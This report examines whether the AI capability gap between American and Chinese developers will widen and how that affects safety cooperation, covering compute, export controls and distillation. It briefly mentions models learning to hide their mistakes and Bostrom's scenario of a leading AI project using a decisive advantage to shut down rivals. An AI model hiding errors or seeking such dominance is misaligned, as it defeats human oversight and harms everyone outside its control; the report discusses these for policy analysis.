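# Will the capability gap between rival AI developers widen, and what would that mean for cooperation on safety?

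## What a capability gap is and why its size matters

A capability gap is the difference in ability between the best artificial intelligence (AI) systems of one developer or country and those of another at the same date. Governments are most concerned about the gap between the United States and China. American companies have held the frontier, the highest capability any AI system has reached, since 2023, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months up to the end of 2025. The questions here are whether the gap will grow and whether its size makes it easier or harder for rivals to cooperate on safety, which means preventing AI systems from causing catastrophic harm through misuse or a loss of human control.

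Whether the gap will widen and what that would mean for cooperation are separate questions. Two people who expect American companies to pull away can still disagree about cooperation, because one thinks a country far ahead has no reason to negotiate and the other thinks its lead removes the pressure to rush.

### Who the rivals are

The leading American developers are private companies, chiefly OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. Their main Chinese counterparts are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and Zhipu AI, which built some of its models with Tsinghua University. University groups and state-backed institutes also develop models, and newcomers in India and elsewhere hope to join them. In this report, a leader is any developer at the frontier, and the rest are followers.

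Governments limit what all of these groups can do. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) describes the rules. An academic who wants to work with a colleague in a rival country may have to check whether the colleague's institution is under sanctions and whether the subject of the work is under export control. A company that takes foreign money may have to report the deal to a government committee that screens investments for threats to national security. Even so, American and Chinese researchers write more papers together than researchers from any other two countries, though their governments cooperate on AI far less.

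Companies also set their own limits on who can use their models. Since September 2025, Anthropic has denied access to users in China and to firms anywhere that are majority-owned by Chinese entities, as Anthropic executive Chhabra (2025) told the US Senate.

AI companies cannot commit their countries on the largest decisions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow its progress so that work on preventing risks could keep up. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI backed the call. Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that President Trump rejected it because the United States must not lose its lead over China. China's state-run *Global Times* also rejected it, complaining that the proposal was a device to preserve an American monopoly (quoted by the newsletter writer Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered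 the Hardest Test*).

### Gap and lag

A capability gap is the difference between two developers' systems on some scale of ability. News reports that mention "the gap" usually give a lag instead, which is how many months ago the leader was where the follower is now. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a widely used index of AI performance, level with an OpenAI model from 3.4 months earlier, while the best American model scored 60. The lag was therefore 3.4 months and the gap was 9 points. Converting one into the other requires knowing how fast the leader was improving.

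The same lag in months means a larger gap in ability when progress is faster. Suppose we measure ability by the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. In an invented example, the leader's models manage 32-hour tasks and the follower is 8 months behind. If ability doubles every 8 months, the follower's models manage 16-hour tasks, so the leader is ahead by a factor of 2. If ability doubles every 4 months, the follower is two doublings behind and its models manage 8-hour tasks, so the leader is ahead by a factor of 4. In general, a lag of L months with a doubling time of D months puts the leader ahead by a factor of 2^(L/D).

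When progress speeds up, a constant lag in time means a growing gap in capability. One observer can correctly report that China is no further behind in time than last year, while another correctly reports that the United States is pulling away in capability. The faster case is also the realistic one. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the commentator scaling01 (2026) puts the doubling time for software tasks at about four months.

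The measured gap also depends on the index used. When Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, scaling01 calculated a lag of about 1.5 months on an index that gives heavy weight to agent tasks and short coding problems. The lag was about 5.3 months on Epoch AI's index, which estimates a single underlying ability from many tests and adjusts for each test's difficulty. Both figures cover only released models. Tang Jie, chief scientist of Zhipu AI, warned in eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* that the true gap may be widening unseen, because American companies keep many of their models private.

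### What moves a follower forward

A follower advances partly through its own research, and the main input to that research is compute, meaning the chips, data centers and electricity that train and run AI. A developer must divide its compute among serving customers, building stronger models and studying safety. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China.

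The rest of a follower's progress comes from diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader through any channel, including published papers, hiring and theft. In *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, compares diffusion to drafting in a bicycle race, where the rider behind keeps pace with much less effort. It estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind without diffusion.

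Two ways for capabilities to spread between developers come up constantly in this debate. The first, distillation, means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer can legitimately do this with its own models to make a cheaper version of a large system, but American officials and companies accuse Chinese firms of doing it to American models without permission, as NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* recounts. The second is the release of open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone can then download, run and alter the model, and no one can recall it.

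Automated AI research, in which AI systems design and test better AI systems, could change the balance between a developer's own research and diffusion. If these systems do it well, a developer can use compute to do the work of research staff, and a lead in chips becomes a lead in discoveries. The think tank IFP finds good evidence of rapid progress toward full automation, but says it is much less clear how much this would speed up AI as a whole.

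### Catch-up time

The catch-up time is how long the follower would need to draw level if the leader stopped today. It matters a great deal to anyone considering a pause, and neither the gap nor the lag measures it. It may differ from the lag because a halt would also cut off what the follower was learning from the leader.

Suppose that a leader is 60 points ahead on some scale and both sides gain 10 points a month, so the lag is 6 months. If the follower gains all 10 points from its own research, it catches up 6 months after the leader halts. If it instead gains 2 points from its own research and 8 from diffusion, which closes a fixed share of the gap each month, catching up takes about 12 months. Diffusion slows after the halt because there is less left to learn as the gap shrinks. It yields 4 points a month when the gap is 30 points and 2 when it is 15.

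A third case separates the measures further. Let the follower gain 10 points a month by its own research while the leader gains 20.

| The follower | Gap | Lag | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|---|
| keeps pace by its own research | 60 points | 6 months | 6 months |
| keeps pace mostly by diffusion | 60 points | 6 months | 12 months |
| does its own research at half the leader's speed | 60 points | 3 months | 6 months |

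The last row shows the shortest lag of the three, but it is the only one in which the follower is falling further behind.

The economist Li Gan (2026) gives the general rule in *Agreements Have a Clock*. If diffusion closes a share δ of the gap each month, and u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research when the leader halts, the catch-up time is ln(1 + u)/δ. In the second row, δ is 8/60 and u is 4, which gives the 12 months. Similarly, in Gan's main scenario, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a halted leader. From those two figures, Gan infers that diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's progress at the start. This inference depends on the figures, which are judgments by a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, rather than measurements.

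Catch-up time can change even when the capability gap doesn't, so inspectors who measured only the gap would miss the change. Suppose both countries in Gan's scenario stop improving their models but keep installing chips, with compute doubling every six months. After two years the gap would be the same, but the follower could close it in 5.74 months instead of 12 because a secret program would have far more compute.

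### Three kinds of cooperation on safety

Some forms of cooperation require much more of the parties than others. The least demanding is sharing safety findings. If a group discovers that a common training method teaches models to hide their mistakes, it can publish the result, and a rival can act on it the next day. A leader can even do this alone. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorized detonation of nuclear weapons in the early 1960s, because both countries would benefit from avoiding an accidental escalation.

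A safety finding may have other uses. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers steer its training, makes models safer and improves their performance. A leader may reasonably worry that sharing such findings helps a rival catch up. If this kind of cooperation fails, it will probably fail without attracting much attention, as groups stop publishing or governments stop them, and a laboratory in one country repeats an accident that a laboratory in another already knew how to prevent.

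Rivals can also agree on common tests and rules, such as what counts as an AI incident or what level of risk should stop a release. Bucknall and colleagues judge it relatively safe to cooperate on shared protocols and on verification research, which develops technical ways to check another party's claims about its models or data centers. They are warier of joint testing. A serious test of whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon draws on knowledge that governments guard closely. If cooperation fails, rivals might have no common rules, so that a model one country's testers would have stopped goes on sale from another country. They might equally sign an agreement that nobody can check.

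Jointly slowing down asks the most. The usual word is pacing, which means holding development to a speed that safety work can match, as opposed to racing. IFP objects that the term is vague, and the objection is fair. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, lists four quite different policies under that name:

- a temporary halt to all improvement of frontier models;
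- minimum shares of compute for outside customers (perhaps 70%) and for openly published safety research (perhaps 25%);
- a rule that only models at least nine months old may assist in AI research;
- a ceiling on the risk that each company may run, as outside assessors estimate it.

A joint slowdown can fail because the parties never agree, so both race even though neither wants to. Or they may agree, and one may then advance in secret, which is called a breakout. The party that kept its word then has limited time to find out and respond before it loses its position. This response window depends on catch-up time, so it can close even if the gap stays the same.

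The size of the lead matters far more for some of these forms of cooperation than for others. A leader usually gives up little of its lead by publishing a safety finding, but it would lose all of it by pausing alone for a year if its rival needed 12 months to catch up. Joint papers by American and Chinese scientists are therefore weak evidence that their governments could pause together, and the collapse of talks on a pause would be a poor reason to stop sharing safety research.

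### Four views

Some participants in the debate have a stake in its outcome. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that the American lead can grow and that a large lead would help cooperation. Anthropic sells some of the leading models, and the tighter chip controls it recommends would hold back its Chinese competitors. Its arguments therefore need support from other sources, though its stake does not make them wrong.

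Some expect the capability gap to widen because a leader with more compute can run more automated research, and each advance speeds up the next. Others expect followers to keep catching up because AI knowledge is "leaky", as an essay in Lawfare puts it, and copying a proven method takes fewer resources than discovering it.

One view is that a large lead makes cooperation easier, because the leader has time to slow down and can bargain from a strong position. Another is that near-equals cooperate better, because neither can count on winning outright and neither has to sign an agreement that keeps it in second place.

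## The case that the gap will widen

The idea that one AI developer could pull far ahead of the rest is older than OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. In late 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of a research institute on the risks of advanced AI, and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, debated it for weeks on the blog Overcoming Bias. Their debate was about single projects rather than countries.

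Yudkowsky thought one project could leap ahead of the rest of the world. A human inventor who builds a better tool still has the same brain, but an AI that improves its own design is better able to make the next improvement. If each gain makes the next one easier, a small group's system could go from unremarkable to unmatched before anyone else had time to copy it. He cited human evolution as a precedent for a modest change in design having enormous results, since human brains are built much like those of chimpanzees, yet only humans have reached the Moon.

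Hanson expected many groups to share the progress. He argued that farming and industry had spread widely because innovators traded with, copied and hired from one another, and because no single invention accounted for much of an economy's output. One of his examples was the computing pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who set out in the 1960s to build tools that would help his team build better tools. Engelbart's group invented the computer mouse and much else, but it never dominated the industry, because a successful company needed more than good tools. Hanson thought an AI's ability would likewise come more from a large stock of knowledge, which projects could trade, than from one insight about design.

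Much therefore depended on whether AI systems could share knowledge, and Yudkowsky doubted that systems with different designs could usefully do so. Hanson has been closer to right on that point so far, since distillation comes close to this kind of sharing. But Yudkowsky's feedback loop, in which better AI speeds up AI development, is still central to the case for a widening gap.

### Bostrom's comparison of lag and takeoff

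In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom framed the dispute as a comparison between two periods. One is the lag between the leading project and its nearest follower. The other is the takeoff, in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it.

Bostrom estimated the lag from earlier technology races. The Soviet Union tested a fission bomb four years after the United States and a hydrogen bomb about a year after. The United States launched a satellite less than four months after the Soviet Union. Bostrom concluded that typical lags run from a few months to a few years. Better surveillance might shorten them, but some teams will always have better staff or better luck. A rival that sees a superior method may also need months to switch to it.

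If the takeoff lasts days or weeks, the leader will almost certainly finish it before any follower starts. If it lasts decades, several projects will go through it at the same time, and none will be far ahead at any point. A takeoff of months or a few years could go either way.

Even when two projects' takeoffs overlap, their capabilities may end far apart, because progress may speed up along the way. In Bostrom's example, a takeoff lasts one year and the second project is six months behind the first. The AI takes nine months to reach a crossover point, after which it does most of the work of improving itself, and three more months to reach superintelligence. When the first project reaches superintelligence, the second is still three months short of the crossover point.

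| Stage | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Human level | month 0 | month 6 |
| Crossover point | month 9 | month 15 |
| Superintelligence | month 12 | month 18 |

The leader has superintelligence three months before the follower reaches the crossover point. Bostrom thought this could give the leader a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals, and that the leader could use it to shut down the other projects.

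How much a lag matters therefore depends on how long the takeoff lasts. Chinese models lagged by an average of seven months up to the end of 2025, which is longer than a three-month takeoff but a small fraction of a ten-year one. In Bostrom's example, the leader's only advantage is an earlier start, since the follower passes through the same stages at the same speed. In the present-day argument, the follower will also progress more slowly than the leader.

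### How much compute each country has

Anthropic gives a full version of the argument that the gap will widen in its May 2026 paper. American developers have far more compute than Chinese ones. More compute lets developers run more experiments and so find better methods. Better models bring in revenue, which pays for more compute. Secrecy and export controls keep the methods and chips from reaching developers that are behind.

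Published estimates of the American advantage in compute differ widely, mostly because they count different things. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the think tank CSIS, counts chips regardless of their performance. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to estimate where the world's AI computing power has ended up since 2022, and includes the chips that China makes itself. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026) estimates each country's current total, weighting each chip by its performance. IFP counts only compute produced in 2026 and assumes that China gets none from abroad.

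| What the estimate counts | American advantage |
|---|---|
| Number of AI chips at the end of 2025 | 3 to 1 |
| Computing power acquired since 2022 | 7 to 1 |
| Total computing power in early 2026 | between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1 |
| Computing power made in 2026, with no exports or smuggling to China | between 21 to 1 and 49 to 1 |

The last row is hypothetical, but it matters most for the future. China's present stock includes many American chips, some of them smuggled. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's AI compute, though the number could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. If the United States could cut off China's supply of foreign chips, the American advantage would move toward the figure in the last row as the foreign chips China already has wore out.

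In its best-known figures, Anthropic expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Both figures come from McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a Council on Foreign Relations analysis that argues for keeping export controls. It multiplies the performance of each company's planned chips by the number the company is likely to make. The figures Anthropic uses are from a deliberately generous scenario in which Huawei makes two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027. In McGuire's median case, Huawei makes half as many chips, and the figures are under 3% in 2026 and 1% in 2027.

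Epoch AI reached a similar result in a newer estimate from September 2026, which put Huawei's output for the year at 1.5 million chips and Nvidia's at 5.9 million. On paper, each Huawei chip has about a seventh of the performance of an Nvidia chip, so Huawei's share of computing power comes to less than 4%, with an upper bound of 6%. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory chips that feed data to the processor. If Huawei had only Chinese-made memory, its share could stay around 1% through 2028.

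These percentages compare one year's output from two companies, so they are a poor guide to how the two countries' compute compares. Chinese developers also use Nvidia chips that they have bought, smuggled or rented, and American developers also use chips from Google and Amazon. Citing only "one study", Anthropic says the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if it tightened its restrictions. That figure is plausible, but it is within the range AI Frontiers gives for the present, so by that estimate tighter controls would preserve the American advantage rather than enlarge it.

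The case for a widening gap depends heavily on chips, because China isn't short of the other inputs. Chhabra told the Senate that China added over 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, more than ten times what the United States added. McGuire judges that China also equals or surpasses the United States in data, research talent and new algorithms.

### How compute becomes better methods

The capability gap will widen only if being ahead helps a developer improve faster than its rivals. A tenfold advantage in compute wouldn't be enough by itself, because both sides could still improve at the same rate, with one always ahead.

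Research could widen the gap because developers find better training methods largely by trying them, and each trial uses chips. Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that OpenAI spent most of its 2024 compute on research rather than on training or running its public models. In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei calls the results of such research compute multipliers. A method with a multiplier of 2 achieves for $5 million what used to cost $10 million. He writes that every frontier company regularly finds multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes one of 2, and very occasionally one of 10.

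An invented example shows when multipliers widen the gap. Suppose that the leader has 10 units of compute and the follower has 1. If both learn of a method with a multiplier of 2, they have the equivalent of 20 units and 2, and the ratio is still 10 to 1. If the leader finds the method and keeps it secret, the ratio becomes 20 to 1. In general,

effective advantage = (leader's compute ÷ follower's compute) × (leader's multiplier ÷ follower's multiplier).

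More experiments help the leader widen its lead only if it can keep some of its findings secret. Otherwise, its research spending also funds its rivals' progress.

Compute also determines how many copies of a model a country can run. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) compares AI systems to remote employees and points out that a country with about ten times the compute can run far more of them, even if both countries' models are equally good. If these systems can do AI research, the country with more chips can have more of them doing it.

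### Whether scarcity makes followers efficient

A common objection is that a shortage of chips forces followers to find cleverer methods. The usual example is DeepSeek, whose V3 model came close to the best American models on some tasks in late 2024, after a training run that the company said cost about $6 million.

Amodei replied that this was roughly to be expected. Amodei guessed that the cost of reaching a given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year, so a new model ought to cost three or four times less than an equally good one from the previous year. Amodei counted another factor of 2 because V3 was somewhat weaker than its American rivals. A training cost about eight times lower would then fit the trend. DeepSeek also wasn't desperately short of chips. It reportedly had 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips worth around $1 billion, perhaps a half or a third of what a major American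 company had. If that report is right, DeepSeek is a weak example of what a developer can achieve with few chips.

Anthropic's more general reply is that better methods make compute more productive but do not replace it, and that finding them takes compute. When a follower publishes an efficient method, the leader can apply it to ten times as many chips.

This reply is good, but it does not show that a developer with a tenth of the chips finds only a tenth of the improvements, since that developer may choose its experiments more carefully. Amodei also predicted that the period in which several companies could build good reasoning models would end quickly as spending rose. That has not happened among released models. Eighteen months later, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was still less than six months behind.

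Chinese developers provide better evidence that chips matter, because they have little reason to advertise that American controls are working. According to McGuire, DeepSeek has repeatedly named access to compute as its biggest constraint, most recently in a December 2025 technical paper.

### How revenue pays for compute

The advantage can also compound through sales. As the Carnegie Endowment describes, more chips lead to better products, which earn more money to spend on research and chips. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026) puts the combined annualized revenue of the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion in August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much as those two, according to Epoch AI.

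Much of the money goes on compute. Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%* examined the accounts of Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI), and found that each spent more on compute than on everything else combined. Each company's total spending was two to three times its revenue, so revenue alone did not yet cover compute, and investors were paying the rest.

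The largest American investors are the cloud companies. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion in AI over three years. But McGuire thinks Chinese cloud companies spend so little mainly because they cannot get the chips. Chinese orders support this explanation. By January 2026, Chinese buyers had reportedly ordered more than two million of Nvidia's H200 chips, which cost about $27,000 each according to IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026). Those orders total some $54 billion, about as much as Alibaba planned to invest over three years. If Washington lifted its export controls, much of the difference in spending might disappear.

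### Secrecy and chip export controls

A leading developer can slow the spread of its methods by restricting who uses its models. Anthropic released its Mythos Preview model in April 2026 only to selected partners, and rivals without access cannot train their own models on its answers. Chips are easier to restrict than ideas because they are physical goods that have to be shipped.

The United States has banned exports to China of AI chips at least as powerful as Nvidia's A100 since October 2022. It extended the ban in October 2023 to the H800, which the first rules had allowed, and in December 2024 to high-bandwidth memory. The United States and its allies also restrict sales of the machines that make advanced chips. Epoch AI expects that through 2030, Huawei's manufacturer will fit only about half as many transistors into the same area as Nvidia's manufacturer.

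President Trump loosened the controls in December 2025 by allowing sales of the H200, which has over six times the processing power of the best chip Nvidia could previously sell to China. Under a rule issued in January 2026, officials consider each application separately, and Chinese customers may buy at most half as many of these chips as American customers do. IFP estimated that this could let China import up to a million chips, with about four times the computing power of the chips it could make itself that year.

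The Commerce Department had approved the sale of 879,868 H200s and similar chips to China by May 2026 (Associated Press, *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports*, 2026). But in July a Commerce official told Congress that only a very small quantity had arrived (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026). In November, Nvidia said that it had stopped shipping H200s to China.

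Renting chips overseas was another way around the controls. Anthropic complained in May that the law covered selling chips but not using them remotely, and cited a report that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their main models in Southeast Asian data centers. On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on this. According to Mint's *Nvidia chip row*, the rule restricts overseas data centers from providing substantial computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries, and requires the data centers to investigate who owns their customers. Exporters also need a license to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, which Washington regards as likely smuggling routes. The effect will depend on enforcement. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia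 recorded only $0.6 billion of those exports.

The controls may also encourage China to build up its own chip industry. In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that this drawback matters more if AI takes a decade or longer to affect national power, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. He notes that Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans in 2026 or 2027, whereas Anthropic's paper now focuses on 2028. Anthropic answers that China began subsidizing its chip industry years before the controls. The evidence favors Anthropic for the rest of this decade, because Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. Nobody has comparable evidence for the 2030s, so the argument from chips is much stronger for people who expect the decisive advances soon.

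### The forecast of a 12 to 24 month lead

Anthropic concludes that if the United States stops smuggling, remote access and distillation, it may be able to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. The company had an immediate interest in persuading people of this. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* (2026) points out that Anthropic's paper came out during Trump's visit to China and while Congress was debating chip controls. Epoch AI's figures support Anthropic's claims about compute, but the estimate of 12 to 24 months is Anthropic's own judgment, and the company cites no study and shows no calculation for it.

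ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers would be 13 to 14 months behind without diffusion. If that is roughly right, even the low end of Anthropic's range would require the United States to stop nearly all diffusion, including through published papers and hiring, which chip controls do not affect. A lead of 24 months would also require American progress to speed up, or Chinese progress to slow down, for reasons beyond the loss of diffusion.

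## The case that followers will keep catching up

People who expect followers to keep up doubt that any government can stop as much diffusion as Anthropic's forecast requires, because knowledge leaves a leading company by several routes, and a follower that loses one can use the others. Recent history supports their view, as Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier with roughly a tenth of America's compute.

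### Why following is cheaper than leading

A leader pays for its failed experiments as well as its successful ones. Suppose it tries 20 ways of training a model to operate a computer, at $5 million each, and one works. The discovery costs $100 million, but a follower that learns which method worked can repeat it for $5 million. Even if the follower can only narrow the search to four methods, it pays at most $20 million. The real savings may be large, because OpenAI has used much of its compute for research.

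A follower also saves money by arriving later. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of using a model to reach a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. Training costs seem to have fallen more slowly. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites figures that put the cost of training a model as good as GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model of 2020, at $4.6 million in 2020 and $450,000 by 2022, a fall of about 70% a year.

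These savings produce a cycle in which a leading company makes an advance, then other developers work out what it did and close the gap. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) traces this cycle through three periods since 2022. In its tests, open-weight models have caught up about twice as fast in each period as in the one before.

### DeepSeek R1

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that reasoned at length before answering. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that did the same kind of reasoning. Investors feared that strong models might need far fewer chips, and Nvidia lost roughly $600 billion of market value in a day.

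Much of the alarm was about the $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported spending to train V3, the model it built R1 on. OpenAI had spent more than $100 million on GPT-4, as Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* reports. DeepSeek's figure excludes the cost of earlier research.

Amodei's point that V3 was roughly on the trend also holds for this comparison. According to Cloutier and colleagues, GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, which puts the end of training in August 2022. If training costs fall by 70% a year, a $100 million run in August 2022 would cost about $6 million by December 2024, when DeepSeek released V3. A result on the trend is stronger evidence that followers will keep up than a one-off breakthrough would be, because other followers can benefit from the same trend.

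R1 did not quite match its American rival, o1-preview, until an update in May 2025, by Cloutier and colleagues' measure. They also say that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work.

### Papers, open models, people and theft

Published research gave rivals some warning of o1. OpenAI had published a paper on rewarding a model for the individual steps of its reasoning, and by mid-2024 every major lab was publishing work on letting models think for longer. Chinese developers also learn from one another, which Nathan Lambert, who builds open models at the research institute Ai2, thinks gives them an advantage. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (2026), he contrasts their deliberate sharing with Silicon Valley, where engineers swap technical secrets with friends after work.

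Open-weight releases spread trained models as well as methods. When the weights of Meta's LLaMA model leaked in March 2023, outside developers quickly built a family of models on it. Meta released the next version openly that summer, and Lambert recalls that researchers in both the United States and China came to use Llama models for their experiments. Alibaba's Qwen models now have that role. But the leading American companies don't release the weights of their best models, so open releases mostly help followers catch up with one another.

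Researchers take knowledge with them when they change jobs. In 2023, a group left Meta for Mistral, a new French company, which by December had released one of the strongest open models of the time. A confidentiality agreement can forbid an engineer from sharing specific secrets, but Abiri points out that it can't remove the engineer's general sense of what works. Abiri also cites a finding that 47% of top AI researchers in 2022 had been undergraduates in China. That figure doesn't measure where they later worked, so it is weaker evidence than it looks.

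Abiri's main example of theft is a 2023 breach at OpenAI that exposed internal details of its AI development. Abiri also mentions the theft of ChatGPT users' passwords, but those would not help anyone train a model. Abiri names no rival that gained from the OpenAI breach, so the public evidence that theft helps followers catch up is thin. But evidence could be hidden, since thieves and their victims both have reasons to keep quiet.

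### Distillation

Distillation is the best documented and most disputed way for followers to catch up. In the simplest version, a developer writes thousands of questions in a field such as programming, sends them to a stronger model and saves the answers. It then trains its own model to give similar answers to similar questions. Answers that include the stronger model's reasoning are especially valuable, because the weaker model can learn how to reach a solution as well as the solution itself.

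Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes two further uses. A developer can have the stronger model grade answers from the developer's own model, then train on the grades. It can also have the stronger model write tasks for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces the successful attempts.

In that report, from February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of holding over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Because Anthropic does not sell to China, the companies went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the harvesting with ordinary customers' requests. Anthropic says it traced some of the traffic to particular DeepSeek researchers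 and senior Moonshot staff.

Anthropic later reported much larger numbers. It attributed over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026). Alibaba's operators allegedly added to every request a fixed instruction that made Claude set out its reasoning first, and used the results to train Qwen models. Moonshot allegedly forwarded some of its own customers' questions to Claude and passed off the answers as coming from its Kimi models.

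Anthropic also accused Alibaba of using Claude to build its training software and research new model designs. This goes beyond distillation, because the follower is using the leader's model to do work that its own researchers would otherwise do. It may also be harder to stop, because requests for help with training software look like ordinary programming requests.

The US government adopted the accusations on September 8, 2026, when the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. They called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and said that the Chinese government probably knew of it. They also called DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure misleading because it left out the true cost of data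 obtained by distillation.

Parts of this advisory are unconvincing. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, many months after R1. DeepSeek may have used them to train later versions, but it can't have used them to train the original R1, which frightened investors in January 2025. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI had released as an open-weight model.

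The next day, China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations baseless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers use everywhere, according to a statement translated in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). It added that American companies' own reports show them distilling Chinese models extensively. The accused companies have said much less. Moonshot declined to comment on the advisory, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*. When Chen and Zhang (2026) reported on an earlier accusation in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, Alibaba had not answered a request from China's state-run *Global Times*.

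Every party here has something to gain. Anthropic wants tighter controls on its competitors, and the ministry is defending its own industry. But the ministry mainly argues that distillation is normal, which doesn't show that it didn't happen, and it very probably did happen on a large scale. It is much less clear how much distillation contributed to the Chinese models, because the number of exchanges doesn't measure how much a model improved by training on them.

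### Kimi K3

Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, released Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* describes it as the largest open language model yet, with 2.8 trillion parameters. On several tests, only the flagship models of Anthropic and OpenAI beat it, and it cost several times less to use. BNN Bloomberg's *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reports that it surprised Silicon Valley. K3 was also more useful than R1. Cloutier and colleagues think it can do many of the programming and agent tasks that Anthropic makes its money from, though they still prefer Anthropic's model for their own work.

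Within days, Moonshot had to stop accepting new users because it lacked the compute to serve them. K3 is thus good evidence that a company with few chips can build a model close to the frontier but will struggle to sell it.

A week after the launch, President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a large scale. Kratsios also said that Moonshot had bought servers with restricted Nvidia chips and had used more such chips in Thailand, probably for training. If the claims about chips are true, K3 is weaker evidence of what a developer can do without advanced American chips.

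Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, responded to the first accusation sarcastically, writing that Fable 5 had gone public on July 1 and K3 had launched on July 15, so Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

This is a good argument against the claim that Moonshot built K3 mainly by copying Fable 5. It doesn't rule out a smaller contribution from copying, because developers can use distilled answers to refine a model they have already built. Anthropic says MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. Older Claude models had also been available to Moonshot for months.

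Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research, found that K3 calls itself Claude in a significant share of its answers. This suggests that Moonshot trained K3 on text written by Claude, but it doesn't show how Moonshot got the text, since people post Claude's answers widely on the public web.

### How much distillation explains

The security agencies' word "core" implies that Chinese progress would falter without distillation, but Lambert doubts this. In February 2026, he thought distillation probably explained much of the catching up but was becoming less relevant as developers relied more on reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own attempts instead of imitating a teacher. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), he thought new rules against distillation would not decide the balance between open and closed models.

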